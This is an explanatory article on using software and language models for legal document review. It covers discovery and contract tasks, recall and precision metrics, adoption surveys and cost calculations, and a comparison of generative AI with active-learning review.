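# Automating repetitive legal review in law firms: which tasks suit software, and what can go wrong

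## Legal review work and the software that does it

In legal review, people at a law firm read large numbers of documents to answer the same few questions about each. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit may hold millions of emails, and its lawyers must work out which ones the other side has a right to see. When a company buys a competitor, it takes on the competitor's contracts, and someone has to find out what is in them before the deal closes. The reading is slow, expensive and mostly dull, though each answer requires a small legal judgment. Lawyers have used software for parts of this work for decades. Since about 2023, that software has increasingly included large language models. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text, produce text in reply to written instructions, and can do the first reading themselves.

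### The tasks and the people who do them

The biggest reviews come from discovery (called disclosure in England and Wales), the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The opponent sends a written request, and a document that falls within it is responsive. Relevance is slightly broader, since a document can matter to the case without falling within the request, but reviewers often use "relevant" and "responsive" interchangeably. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, reports that the search in a large lawsuit may cover from a million to more than a hundred million items. The study was written mostly by staff of Relativity, which sells review software, and the firm Redgrave Data.

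A party may withhold a responsive document if it is privileged, which chiefly means that it is a confidential communication between lawyer and client. Privilege is harder to judge than relevance because it often depends on who the people are and why they were writing. For example, an email from the company's lawyer about lunch is not privileged, but a note in which one engineer passes the lawyer's advice to another may well be. Reviewers usually judge privilege in the same pass as responsiveness, and they may also mark the most important documents, sort documents by issue, and flag health information or trade secrets.

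In clause extraction, the reviewer finds one specified term in every contract in a set. This is common in due diligence, the checking of a company's contracts and records before a purchase or investment. A reviewer might need to find which of 600 leases let the landlord end the lease if the tenant changes owner. For each lease, the reviewer records the passage and its location, or notes that there is no such clause. Checking a contract against a playbook, a client's or firm's written list of acceptable, negotiable and unacceptable terms, adds a step because the reviewer must find the term and then compare it with the list. For example, a playbook might accept a liability cap of one year's fees, let the negotiator go up to two years' fees, and rule out anything higher. A draft with a cap of eighteen months' fees would then be negotiable, but an error in either finding or comparing the cap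 would make the answer wrong.

Unlike the other review tasks, summarising gives the reviewer no fixed set of labels to choose from. The reviewer condenses a long agreement or a series of correspondence into a page, and nothing on that page shows the reader when a fact has been left out.

Omrani and colleagues describe a settled hierarchy for litigation review in the United States. Senior lawyers write a review protocol, a set of instructions between a few pages and several dozen long, which defines what counts as responsive and gives the background to the dispute. Associates (the firm's junior lawyers) or contract lawyers (temporary lawyers supplied by an outside provider) then do the first-level review, reading every document that gets through the filters. A big case can occupy hundreds of them. They refer questions to the senior lawyers, whose answers sometimes change the protocol halfway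 through. More experienced reviewers recheck samples, and a second-level review covers the more sensitive documents, mainly those marked responsive or privileged in the first. When the work is reviewing contracts, the teams are smaller, and associates and paralegals (trained legal staff who are not qualified lawyers) do most of the reading, though outside providers also take on bulk work.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues recount in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* that until the 1990s, large-scale document review meant teams of lawyers spending months in warehouses full of paper. Keyword searching became central in the early 2000s, when the collections went digital, and software that learns from lawyers' decisions followed in the 2010s. The older methods remained in use alongside the newer ones. Omrani and colleagues reported in 2024 that people still commonly reviewed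 hundreds of thousands of documents by hand in large matters.

### How software decides about one email

An invented case illustrates how the methods differ. A dairy is suing the maker of a pump, the Model 7, and has asked for all documents about defects in it. One of the maker's service engineers had emailed a sales manager: "The Hull unit is weeping at the seal again. Can we leave it off Thursday's call?" The dairy's plant is in Hull. A human reviewer who had read the protocol would mark the email responsive in a few seconds.

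A **keyword rule** is a query that the lawyers write in advance, joining search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Here it might be ("Model 7" OR pump\*) AND (defect\* OR leak\* OR fail\*), where the asterisk stands for any ending. The software compares the text of each document with the query and returns a yes or a no, usually with the matching words highlighted. The engineer's email contains none of these terms, so it gets a no. A message to all staff about a failed pumpkin crop gets a yes, because "pumpkin" matches pump\* and "failed" matches fail\*. The lawyers can improve the rule by adding "seal" or "Hull", but they first have to think of those words or find an email that uses them.

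**A trained classifier** is the older form of technology-assisted review, or TAR, in which software ranks or labels documents after learning from lawyers' decisions. Instead of supplying search terms, the lawyers read hundreds or thousands of documents from the case and label each one responsive or not. In a simple version, the software treats a document as a list of words and gives each word a weight, choosing the weights so that the totals separate the two groups as well as possible. If the labelled set included other complaints from Hull, the weights might be +1.3 for "Hull", +1.1 for "seal", +0.6 for "weeping" and −0.1 for "Thursday", with a starting value of −2.2 because most documents are not responsive. The email's total would then be 0.7, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.7), converts to a probability of about 0.67 that the email is responsive.

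The lawyers get back only that number. They can read the collection in order of score, or set a cut-off and treat everything above it as responsive. If nobody had labelled an email about Hull or a seal, the weights for those two words would have stayed near zero and the same email would have scored about 0.15. Active learning is a form of TAR meant to reduce this dependence on the first batch. The software picks the next documents for the reviewers, adjusts its weights to their decisions, and repeats the process.

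Lawyers must label a new set of example documents for each case, because each case has its own definition of responsive. Omrani and colleagues add that documents tend to arrive over months or years, so the labelling is never quite finished. They also point out that the examples include non-responsive documents, which the other side would normally have no right to see, and that lawyers have fought over how much of the training set they must reveal.

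In generative AI review, a language model labels documents by following written instructions, and usually gives its reasons. Omrani and colleagues used the review protocol as the instructions because senior lawyers already write one for human reviewers, and using it removes the need for a large set of labelled examples. Their prototype ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The software fills a standard template with the protocol's description of what is responsive, the names and terms that matter, and the issues in the case. It leaves out the sections on privilege and personal data because unneeded instructions, which a human reader would skip, are likely to make the model's answers worse. It then adds the text of one document and sends everything to the model, repeating this with the same instructions for every document in the set.

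The template instructs the model to cite passages that suggest the document is responsive, give reasons for and against, and only then choose a score. A score of 1 means not responsive, 2 borderline, 3 responsive and 4 very responsive, while 0 means too little information and −1 means an error. If the protocol lists Hull as the dairy's site, a sensible output for the engineer's email would cite the weeping seal, note that the email never names the product, and give a score of 3. The software stores all this with the document for a senior lawyer to review. In the 2024 test, any score of 2 or more counted as responsive.

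The reasons make the label easier to check, but they are also generated text and need checking too. Omrani and colleagues warn that the model may cite a passage that does not exist in the document. Software can catch this by searching the document for the quoted words, although a genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion. Their prototype also classified each document using only that document's contents, as TAR typically does. If the engineer had written only "same problem as Tuesday, keep it quiet", the evidence would be in Tuesday's email, which the model would not have been given.

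The same methods can handle the other tasks if they are given a different question. A rule can search for the names of the company's lawyers or for the phrase "change of control", and a classifier can learn to mark paragraphs that look like liability caps. A language model can extract the clause, compare it with the playbook and explain the difference in a sentence. It can also write the summary, which rules and classifiers cannot do because they produce only a yes-or-no answer or a score.

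### Recall, precision, richness and elusion

A firm judges any of these methods by comparing the labels with reference answers, which are human decisions and can also be wrong. Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 1,000 are responsive, and the software flags 120 documents, 80 of them correctly.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
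| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose lawyers are looking for 100 documents, and a review flags 120, of which 80 are ones they want. Recall is the share of the wanted documents that the review found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that the lawyers wanted, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. When recall is low, the review misses evidence. Low precision mostly leads to wasted reading, or to irrelevant documents going to an opponent if nobody reads them first.

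Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, in this case 10%. It describes the documents rather than the software's performance, but it affects how the other figures should be read. The software in the example labelled 940 of 1,000 documents correctly, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 900. Lawyers who know the field therefore ask for recall and precision and pay little attention to overall accuracy.

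Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that the review should have kept, which here is 20 out of 880, or 2.3%. It is easy to estimate, because a firm only has to read a random sample of the discarded documents. But a low elusion can make a review look better than it was. This review missed one in five responsive documents, despite an elusion of only 2.3%. In a collection with a richness of 1%, a program that discarded everything would have an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero.

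Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If the lawyers lower the cut-off so that the software flags 300 documents, and 95 of these are responsive, recall rises to 95% and precision drops to 32%. Omrani and colleagues found the same trade-off in their live case, where GPT-4 found more of the responsive documents than the contract lawyers did but also raised more false alarms. In a live case, nobody knows the true number of responsive documents. A firm has to estimate it from a sample that experienced lawyers have labelled, so a reported recall of 80% is also an estimate with a margin of error.

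### How many firms use such tools

By late 2026, most lawyers surveyed in the United States and Britain use generative AI for some of their work. Far fewer work at firms that have adopted it firm-wide, and published figures often conflate individual use with firm-wide adoption.

Several US polls of individual legal professionals report similar levels of AI use. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that 47% use it three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use it, up from 30% two years earlier. The legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025 and found that 69% used it, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals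 Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). More than four-fifths of those respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers, which are unlikely to have a million emails to review. In Britain, LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports a figure of 94% among 543 legal professionals in mid-2026. LexisNexis sells legal AI, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than those who don't.

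Firm-wide figures are lower. Among 8am's respondents, 46% said their firm had implemented general-purpose AI tools and 34% said it had tools made for legal work. The best recent evidence on larger American firms comes from a survey of 5,753 firms released alongside Best Lawyers' *Best Law Firms Announces 2027 U.S. Rankings* (2026). *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers in that survey had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year before. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. The British survey shows a similar gap. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* reports that only 29% of organisations had AI embedded in their strategy and operations, up from 17% in January.

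*Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that 94% of more than 500 firms surveyed were "using or exploring" generative AI. All of the firms belong to the International Legal Technology Association, and "exploring" can cover a single trial. Only two products in the survey were fully deployed among the lawyers of at least half the firms. Even when a firm buys a tool, not all of its lawyers necessarily use it. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* says the share of attorneys who use AI tools lags behind the uptake of older systems such as electronic billing.

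AI use for review work specifically is harder to measure. Document review was among the uses that 53% of the British respondents named. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 74% of the legal professionals already working with generative AI used it for document review. But these figures can include both a lawyer who pastes one letter into a chatbot and a team sorting half a million emails. The closest look at large-scale review is ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline* (2026), an April and May 2026 survey of people who work in electronic discovery. Of its 49 respondents, 34 (69%) said their organisations were deploying language models, compared with 39% in autumn 2024. Only 17 of the 49 worked at law firms, and with so small a sample, the 69% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way through chance alone.

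## Choosing which review tasks to automate

### Finding the candidates

A whole case or deal is too large a unit for deciding what to automate. Suppose a client is buying a chain of shops with 600 leases. Someone has to get the leases from the seller, match each amendment to its lease, and find any clause about a change of owner. Someone then has to decide whether this sale would trigger the clause, ask the landlords for consent, and advise the buyer about any who refuse. All of this can count as due diligence. Software can do most of the clause-finding but very little of the bargaining with landlords, so the firm will learn more by asking about each task than by asking whether AI can "do due diligence".

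*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders (lawyers for people who cannot afford one), argues for splitting work in the same way, because the risks and remedies vary so much between tasks. Its questions for each piece of work are a reasonable start: what could software take over, which part deserves a lawyer's full attention, and what could go wrong?

Test results also suggest that small tasks suit software better. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, collected scores on legal AI tests up to October 2026. All three work for micro1, a company that makes some of these tests. On a set of multi-step assignments from Harvey, a legal AI company, the leading model fully passed about 25% of tasks, up from about 7% in May. A separate evaluation of the same test found that the best model met about 83% of the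 individual marking criteria. Much of the gap arises because a model must meet every criterion to fully pass a task. If a task had ten criteria, and the model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 16% of the time. A firm that gives the software one question at a time can correct each answer before anyone relies on it.

A task's practice area is a poor guide to whether software will do it well. Zhang and colleagues report relatively high scores for patent and tax work on the Harvey test, but on a contract-review test, models did better with commercial leases than with intellectual property licences. The ranking of practice areas depends on which tasks the test-makers happened to pick from each.

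A firm can start with its billing records to see where its hours go. An article in Above the Law (2025), which also promotes a billing-analysis product, recommends working out which tasks recur, which level of lawyer does each one, and what comes back for rework. Frequent rework may mean that the process is wasteful, or that the task needs someone more experienced. Handoffs also matter, because documents that software reads in a day may then wait for the senior lawyer who checks them. A firm can't tell how much time automation saved unless it measured the old process first.

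The review task a firm does most often may not be the one that takes the most time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates a task's share of working time from how often people do it and how long each instance takes. Suppose a firm checks 15 confidentiality agreements a week at half an hour each, and runs three large lease reviews a year at 400 hours each. The 780 agreements take 390 hours a year, while the three lease reviews take 1,200.

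Time records have errors, and they are often vague. A writer in the ABA Journal describes testing software that found 166 entries out of 14,744, only about 1%, whose parts did not add up to the total billed. Vague entries are a bigger problem for an inventory. The firm can learn almost nothing about review from an entry like "review documents, call with client, revise memo, 6.2 hours", even if the arithmetic is right. Hours also don't show how many documents someone read. The firm therefore has to ask the people who do the work, and their answers are probably good enough for a rough ranking. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had ten lawyers rank legal tasks by how long one instance takes, the average correlation between a lawyer's ranking and the group's was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order.

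### Where lawyers' hours go

Before language models arrived, law professor Dana Remus and economist Frank Levy built something close to an industry-wide inventory of lawyers' work in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017). They used the bills that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, which came to $2.31 billion for 2014 alone. They sorted the 114 standard task codes on the bills into 13 kinds of work, then judged, partly from interviews with lawyers and software developers, how much the technology of the time would reduce lawyers' hours on each.

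| Expected effect | Kinds of work | Share of hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Share of hours, smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review for discovery | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, document drafting, case administration, due diligence, legal research | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Light | Court work, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, negotiation, other communication, document management | 56.0% | 55.7% |

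The 4% was much lower than newspaper stories about software replacing large numbers of lawyers would suggest. Even associates in their first two years at the largest firms billed only 8.5% of their hours to document review. Software probably hadn't already taken over the rest, since the figure was just 6% in 2012, before TAR was in wide use. Remus and Levy think it more likely that clients had already moved the work to contract lawyers and cheaper providers, whose hours aren't in the data. Their category also excludes reading done for due diligence. So 4% understates how much review a large case involves, and a firm that looks only at its own lawyers' time will underestimate it too.

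Remus and Levy assumed that software would remove 85% of the hours in the strong group, 19% in the moderate group and 5% in the light group. For the largest firms, that would save about 14% of all hours, more than half of it from the moderate group. A modest reduction in legal analysis, which took up 28.5% of the hours, would save more hours than nearly eliminating discovery review. But the total is a rough guess, because the 19% comes from a case study of a bank's processing department and the 5% from a case study of electronic medical records.

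The hours are still useful as history, but the ratings are out of date. Remus and Levy put legal writing in the light group because no software could then construct a legal argument. Of the AI users in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 59% used it to draft briefs or memos, according to the NY Daily Record (2026), and 80% used it for legal research. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work* reports a lower figure for research, 66%, from a January 2026 survey of 848 British legal professionals, and 52% for summarising documents and drafting internal know-how.

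These surveys count the people who use AI, but the share of working time it saves looks much smaller. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask American workers who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In legal occupations, the saving was 0.4% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024, 6.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and 3.5% in the second quarter of 2026. On a 40-hour week, 3.5% is less than an hour and a half. This fits the view of Jen Leonard, a consultant quoted by Law360, that most use is still "surface level", such as polishing emails. The survey may miss some large savings, though, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours, which covers a reviewer who saved five hours and one who saved thirty.

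### What makes a task suitable

The Above the Law article also lists document review, summarising and standard motions as tasks to automate, and negotiation and trial strategy as tasks to leave to people. The list is a sensible first guess, but a firm with 40 leases to read can't tell from it whether automation is worth the trouble. To decide that, the firm needs to know why some tasks suit software.

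Volume matters because someone has to write the instructions, test them on sample documents and fix them, which takes about as long for 20 leases as for 2,000. Remus and Levy thought TAR inefficient for small cases for this reason. Written instructions have since reduced this work but not eliminated it. The volume can also build up over a year, as it does with confidentiality agreements. However, only documents whose owners permit the use of AI should count towards it. In their model, Zhang and colleagues assume that a client's benefit from AI is fixed while the risk grows with the value of the matter, so the client forbids AI on the most valuable matters. The assumption is plausible, and if it holds, a firm's largest matters may not be available for automation.

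The question should be the same for every document, so that the firm can test the instructions on some of the documents and learn something about the rest. Remus and Levy made a similar distinction between discovery, where one definition of "responsive" applies to the whole collection, and due diligence, where lawyers also look for problems that nobody has listed in advance. Current language models are much better than the software of 2017 at detecting oddities, but the firm cannot calculate what share of them the software found, because nobody has a list of them.

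The text given to the software should contain all the facts needed for the answer. A lease may forbid a change of owner while a letter signed three years later allows it, and software that reads only the lease will give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. The firm can often fix this by putting the lease and its amendments into one file, but not when the missing fact is only in somebody's memory.

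Software saves no time if checking its answer takes as long as doing the task by hand. Clause extraction is quick to check when the software finds a clause, because it can quote the text and give the page, and a lawyer can look it up in a minute or two. But if the software reports that a lease has no such clause, the only complete check is to read the whole lease.

Lawyers also need to agree on the right answer. A firm can test this by having two experienced lawyers review the same 50 documents without conferring. If they disagree on ten, a program that matched one of them perfectly would score 80% against the other. The firm should then rewrite the question before blaming the software, since the lawyers may be reading a vague definition in different ways.

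Finally, the firm has to be able to tolerate the software's errors, because it will make some. A lawyer can dismiss an unnecessary flag on a harmless clause in a few minutes, but handing a privileged letter to an opponent can be hard to undo.

The ratings in this table are judgements about a typical matter, and a particular case could easily change them.

| Task | Volume | Same question | Facts in the text | Quick to check | Lawyers agree | Cost of an error | Suitability |
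|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a million emails for responsiveness | High | Yes, within one case | Mostly | Yes, one at a time | Mostly | Usually moderate | Good |
| Identifying privileged documents | High | Yes | Often not: depends on people's roles | Sometimes | Less often | High | Software suggests, lawyers decide |
| Finding one clause in 600 leases | High | Yes | Yes, with amendments | Yes, if the clause exists | Usually | Varies by lease | Good |
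| Checking confidentiality agreements against a playbook | High over a year | Yes | Yes, with the playbook | Yes | Yes, if the playbook is precise | Usually low | Good |
| Summarising one long correspondence | Low | No | Mostly | No: omissions don't show | Only on the main points | Depends on its use | As an aid to reading |
| Searching a company's records for unexpected risks | High | No | Often not | No | Often not | High | As an extra search |

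A task that fails a test may still be worth partly automating. Software can summarize a long correspondence to give a lawyer a useful first view, provided that the lawyer reads the letters themselves when a decision depends on them. In privilege review, software can gather the documents likely to be privileged, and the firm can then decide how much a lawyer still needs to read. Tasks in which errors do serious harm are the hardest to make suitable for software, because better instructions can make errors rarer but can't reduce the harm each one does.

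### When does automation pay for itself?

In the lease example, reasonable but invented figures would be 40 minutes for a lawyer to read a lease and 8 minutes to check the software's output, a saving of 32 minutes per lease. If set-up takes 30 hours (1,800 minutes), the firm recovers that time after about 56 leases (1,800 ÷ 32).

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, a fixed cost divided by the saving per unit, for a company deciding whether to bring a category of legal work in-house. They assume that the work is equally good either way. A firm can't assume that about software, so it should subtract the cost of any additional errors:

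Leases needed = set-up hours ÷ (hours saved per lease − extra misses per lease × hours each miss costs)

Suppose the software misses 2 more clauses per 100 leases than a lawyer would, and each miss takes 10 hours to fix. The fixes add an average of 0.2 hours per lease, which cuts the saving to 0.33 hours per lease and raises the break-even point to 90 leases.

| Cost of each extra miss | Net saving per lease | Break-even |
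|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 hours | 56 leases |
| 10 hours | 0.33 hours | 90 leases |
| 20 hours | 0.13 hours | 225 leases |
| More than about 27 hours | Below zero | Never |

Beyond about 27 hours per miss, every additional lease increases the loss. The break-even point also depends on how accurate the lawyers are. If they miss 2 more clauses per 100 than the software does, at 10 hours per miss, it falls to about 41 leases. Firms therefore need to know their own error rate as well as the software's.

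A count of hours also leaves out differences in lawyers' rates. The Above the Law article uses illustrative rates of $650 an hour for a senior associate and $450 for a junior one. If the senior associate does the set-up and the junior one does the reading and checking, the set-up costs $19,500 and each lease saves $240. The break-even point, assuming no extra misses, then rises from 56 leases to about 81. The price of the software would raise it further. Reusing the instructions lowers it. If the next purchase needs only 5 hours of set-up, the firm gains after 15 leases, even if each miss adds 10 hours of work. Whether the firm or its client keeps the gain depends on how the firm charges.

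The firm can also have a lawyer reread in full every lease where the software finds no relevant clause. If half the leases have no such clause, the average check takes 24 minutes instead of 8, and the break-even doubles to about 113 leases. Rereading adds about 27 hours per 100 leases and should prevent the two extra misses, so it is worth doing if the firm would lose more than about 13 hours to each miss. A firm that would lose 30 hours to each miss can therefore still gain from the software if a lawyer does this rereading.

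### Cheap documents with expensive consequences

The price of reviewing a document is a poor guide to the harm a mistake could do. Law firms tend to think of document review as low-value work, and each document does cost little to review. A contract lawyer may spend less than a minute on an email, but that email could decide a lawsuit, and nobody knows which email matters until someone has read it.

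An average can hide this. With 2 extra misses per 100 leases, the firm should expect 12 across the 600. At 10 hours each, they take 120 hours to deal with, and the firm still saves 170 hours overall. Suppose that eleven of the missed clauses are in leases for small shops, and the twelfth is in the lease for the warehouse that supplies them all. The landlord ends that lease, and the dispute takes 500 hours. The misses now take 610 hours, and the firm would have spent less time reading everything by hand. That total excludes the buyer's losses from having no warehouse.

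The firm can avoid much of this risk with little extra work, because in due diligence it usually knows which contracts matter most. If its lawyers read the 20 most valuable leases in full and use the software for the other 580, they lose only about 11 hours of the time saved. This is harder in litigation, where a dangerous email may look like all the others.

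## Sorting documents for litigation

### From collection to production

Responsiveness review is the largest task that suits software and the one researchers have measured most. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, describes discovery as a narrow exception to a general lack of evidence about legal AI. The order of the steps affects how to read that evidence, because the figures for a later step can omit mistakes made in an earlier one.

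In the earlier example, the pump maker's lawyers would first decide which employees are likely to hold relevant documents, then copy those people's emails, chats and files and remove exact duplicates. The American law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that collecting and storing the data remains slow and costly despite AI. Suppose the result is a million documents.

The lawyers may then use search terms to narrow the million documents, which makes every later step cheaper but also discards some responsive documents. If the terms keep 300,000 documents, including 80% of the responsive ones, and the review finds 85% of those, the firm has found only 68% of the responsive documents it collected (0.80 × 0.85). Narrowing made more sense when a person had to read whatever was left. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a June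 2026 test by DecoverAI, which sells discovery software. Running a language model in that test cost between $0.0012 and $0.0813 per document, which would come to between $1,200 and $81,300 for a million documents, plus whatever the review platform charges. With a cheap model, a firm might do better to skip the search terms.

The most detailed public account of the next few steps is the Florida study by Keeling and colleagues, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* issue (2026). They relabelled documents from a closed regulatory matter using Relativity's aiR for Review, a generative AI tool. According to Holland & Knight, a federal court in California treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) in June 2026.

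The team first removed the files that the tool couldn't handle, about 6% of the total. These had no extractable text (images, for example), very little text, or too much. The tool also had trouble with some of the remaining files because it worked only from extracted text, which didn't show whether a box on a checklist was ticked and didn't always include the document's date. When the team used it to find documents on an issue limited to 2023, it flagged 93, of which only 17 were correct. Filtering by date first would probably have removed many of the others.

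The team adapted the instructions from the original review protocol and piloted them on 50 documents at a time. In the first batch, the tool and the original reviewers disagreed about six documents, and two managers from the original review sided with the tool on five. The tool had also rated eight non-responsive documents as borderline, and the team concluded that it was relying too heavily on certain industry terms. They reworded the instructions and tried another 50. This time there were ten disagreements, and the managers sided with the tool on four. The managers had therefore sided against the tool once before the revision and six times after it, but this doesn't show that the revision did harm. Batches of 50 are useful for finding the kinds of mistakes the software makes, but the firm needs a larger, fresh sample to measure how often it makes them.

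The main run of 1,600 documents took about 35 minutes. The tool failed on 26 of them, and a second attempt worked on 10. Nine of the remaining 16 were responsive, so a firm should have a person review such documents rather than count them as non-responsive.

### Choosing a cut-off

The lawyers then have to decide which scores count as responsive. In the Florida study, the tool flagged 554 documents, not counting 368 borderline ones. Of the 554, 469 were responsive, a precision of 84.7%. There were 559 responsive documents in all, so recall was 83.9%. Including the borderline documents raised recall to 96.2% but cut precision to 58.4%.

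The number of extra documents flagged for each extra responsive one found is more useful for choosing than two pairs of percentages. Here it is about five (368 ÷ 69). If a reviewer spends a minute on each document, the firm pays for about five minutes of reading per extra responsive document. Most firms would accept that in a regulatory investigation, but perhaps not in a small invoice dispute.

When recall is already high, raising it further can mean flagging many more documents. In the DecoverAI test, which used 100 documents with 27 responsive, one model found 26 of the 27 but flagged 58 documents. The best-scoring model found about 23 and flagged only 26. Finding about three more responsive documents therefore meant flagging 32 more documents, or about 11 for each one. The test is too small to rank the models, but it shows why a vendor's recall figure is incomplete without the number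 of documents flagged.

American courts expect the effort in discovery to be proportionate to the case, and the Florida article gives 70–75% as a commonly accepted level of recall. A firm should aim higher if a few documents could decide the case. Precision matters more if nobody will read the flagged documents before they go to the opponent.

This makes the last decision, whether people read what the software flagged, important. Someone has to deal with privilege in any case, but rereading for responsiveness is a separate choice. Reviewers raise precision when they remove false alarms, but they lower recall if they remove responsive documents by mistake. Nothing at this stage can raise recall, because reviewers never see the documents that the software discarded.

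### Continuous active learning

Active learning combines several of these steps. The computer scientist Gordon Cormack and the lawyer Maura Grossman developed a version called continuous active learning, in which reviewers always read the top-ranked documents next, until they have found nearly all the responsive ones. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) showed that the process can start from just a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. The pump maker's lawyers could begin with the engineer's email about the weeping seal.

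The lawyers set the cut-off by deciding when to stop reading, rather than by choosing a score. Early on, perhaps 60 of every 100 documents they read are responsive. If only two of the last 100 were, they are now reading 50 documents to find each responsive one, and they can decide whether finding another is worth that much reading. But there may be a new cluster of responsive documents further down, so researchers have worked on better stopping rules. For example, *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) presents a single model that can stop at different recall targets and balance recall against the amount of extra reading.

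A generative tool doesn't learn from earlier documents the way active learning does, according to Relativity's *aiR for Review* documentation. If the lawyers change their minds about what is responsive, they can edit the instructions and run everything again, whereas under active learning they may have to correct thousands of earlier decisions. Continuous active learning also requires someone to read every responsive document, so ten times as many responsive documents take roughly ten times the work, while writing instructions takes hardly any more work for a larger collection.

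### The Redgrave comparison

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a direct comparison of the two approaches, using 45,004 documents from a public archive of papers from Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. Robert Keeling, a co-managing partner of the firm, led both this study and the Florida one. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the team deliberately chose a difficult definition of responsive. A document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a memo about opioid sales did not qualify on that basis alone.

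A lawyer spent 18 hours on the generative review, using aiR for Review. For the other review, a team of 24 spent 1,123 hours over seven business days reading 34,409 documents in the order set by Relativity's active-learning tool. Reviewers later read the other 10,595, so every document had a human label. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the generative tool's output and marked 73 as responsive. His answers served as the reference for both reviews.

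| | Generative AI review | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents flagged, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyer time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

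The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages. The confidence intervals are wide because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in recall, since the two intervals don't overlap. The active-learning team's advantage in precision is less certain because those intervals do overlap.

Each document in the sample stands for about 45 in the collection. The generative tool found 17 more responsive documents in the sample than the active-learning review did, which scales up to about 765. It flagged 104 more documents in all, or about 4,700 in the collection. A firm that switched to the generative tool would therefore have flagged roughly six more documents for each extra responsive one, five of them false alarms. Keeling argues that this is a good trade on many high-stakes matters, and at two minutes a document, twelve minutes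 does seem a short time to spend finding each extra responsive document.

The 18 hours do not include that reading, however. The tool flagged about 10,000 documents across the whole collection. Reading them at two minutes each, roughly the pace of the active-learning team, would take around 335 hours. The saving in lawyer time would still be large, but it would fall from the advertised 98% to a little over two-thirds.

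Legal technology analyst Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the active-learning team's low recall was also a surprise, since the team's own quality check had shown 100%.

Several organisations behind the study had an interest in the result. The discovery company Cimplifi hosted the documents and supplied the reviewers, who didn't know they were taking part in a study. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant, but its *Gold Partner, Gold Standard* advertises its work with aiR and its status as a Relativity partner. Relativity makes both tools in the comparison, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study as independent and offers it for download. Keeling had also praised aiR for Review in a Relativity press release (2024), when he was a partner at another firm, Sidley Austin. Neither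 his account of the study nor the two companies' announcements mention who paid for it.

These connections are a reason to look closely at the design, but they don't make the numbers wrong. Redgrave also shared its data for independent research, which allowed two of the best-known researchers in the field to challenge its conclusion.

### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed Redgrave's data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argued that the 88% and the 64% measure different tasks. The 64% is the recall of software and lawyers together, because the active-learning review counted a document as found only if the software put it forward and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was responsive. The 88% is the recall of software alone, because the generative review counted a document as soon as the software flagged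 it.

The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. If those lawyers made the final decisions, recall could not have exceeded about 66%, even if the software had shown them every responsive document. Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the two tools under the same conditions.

| Who has the last word | Recall, generative tool | Recall, Relativity's active learning |
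|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software | 88% | 97.2% |

With human filtering, the generative tool loses its advantage and falls 4.5 points behind. That gap amounts to about three documents in the sample, so the fairest reading is a tie.

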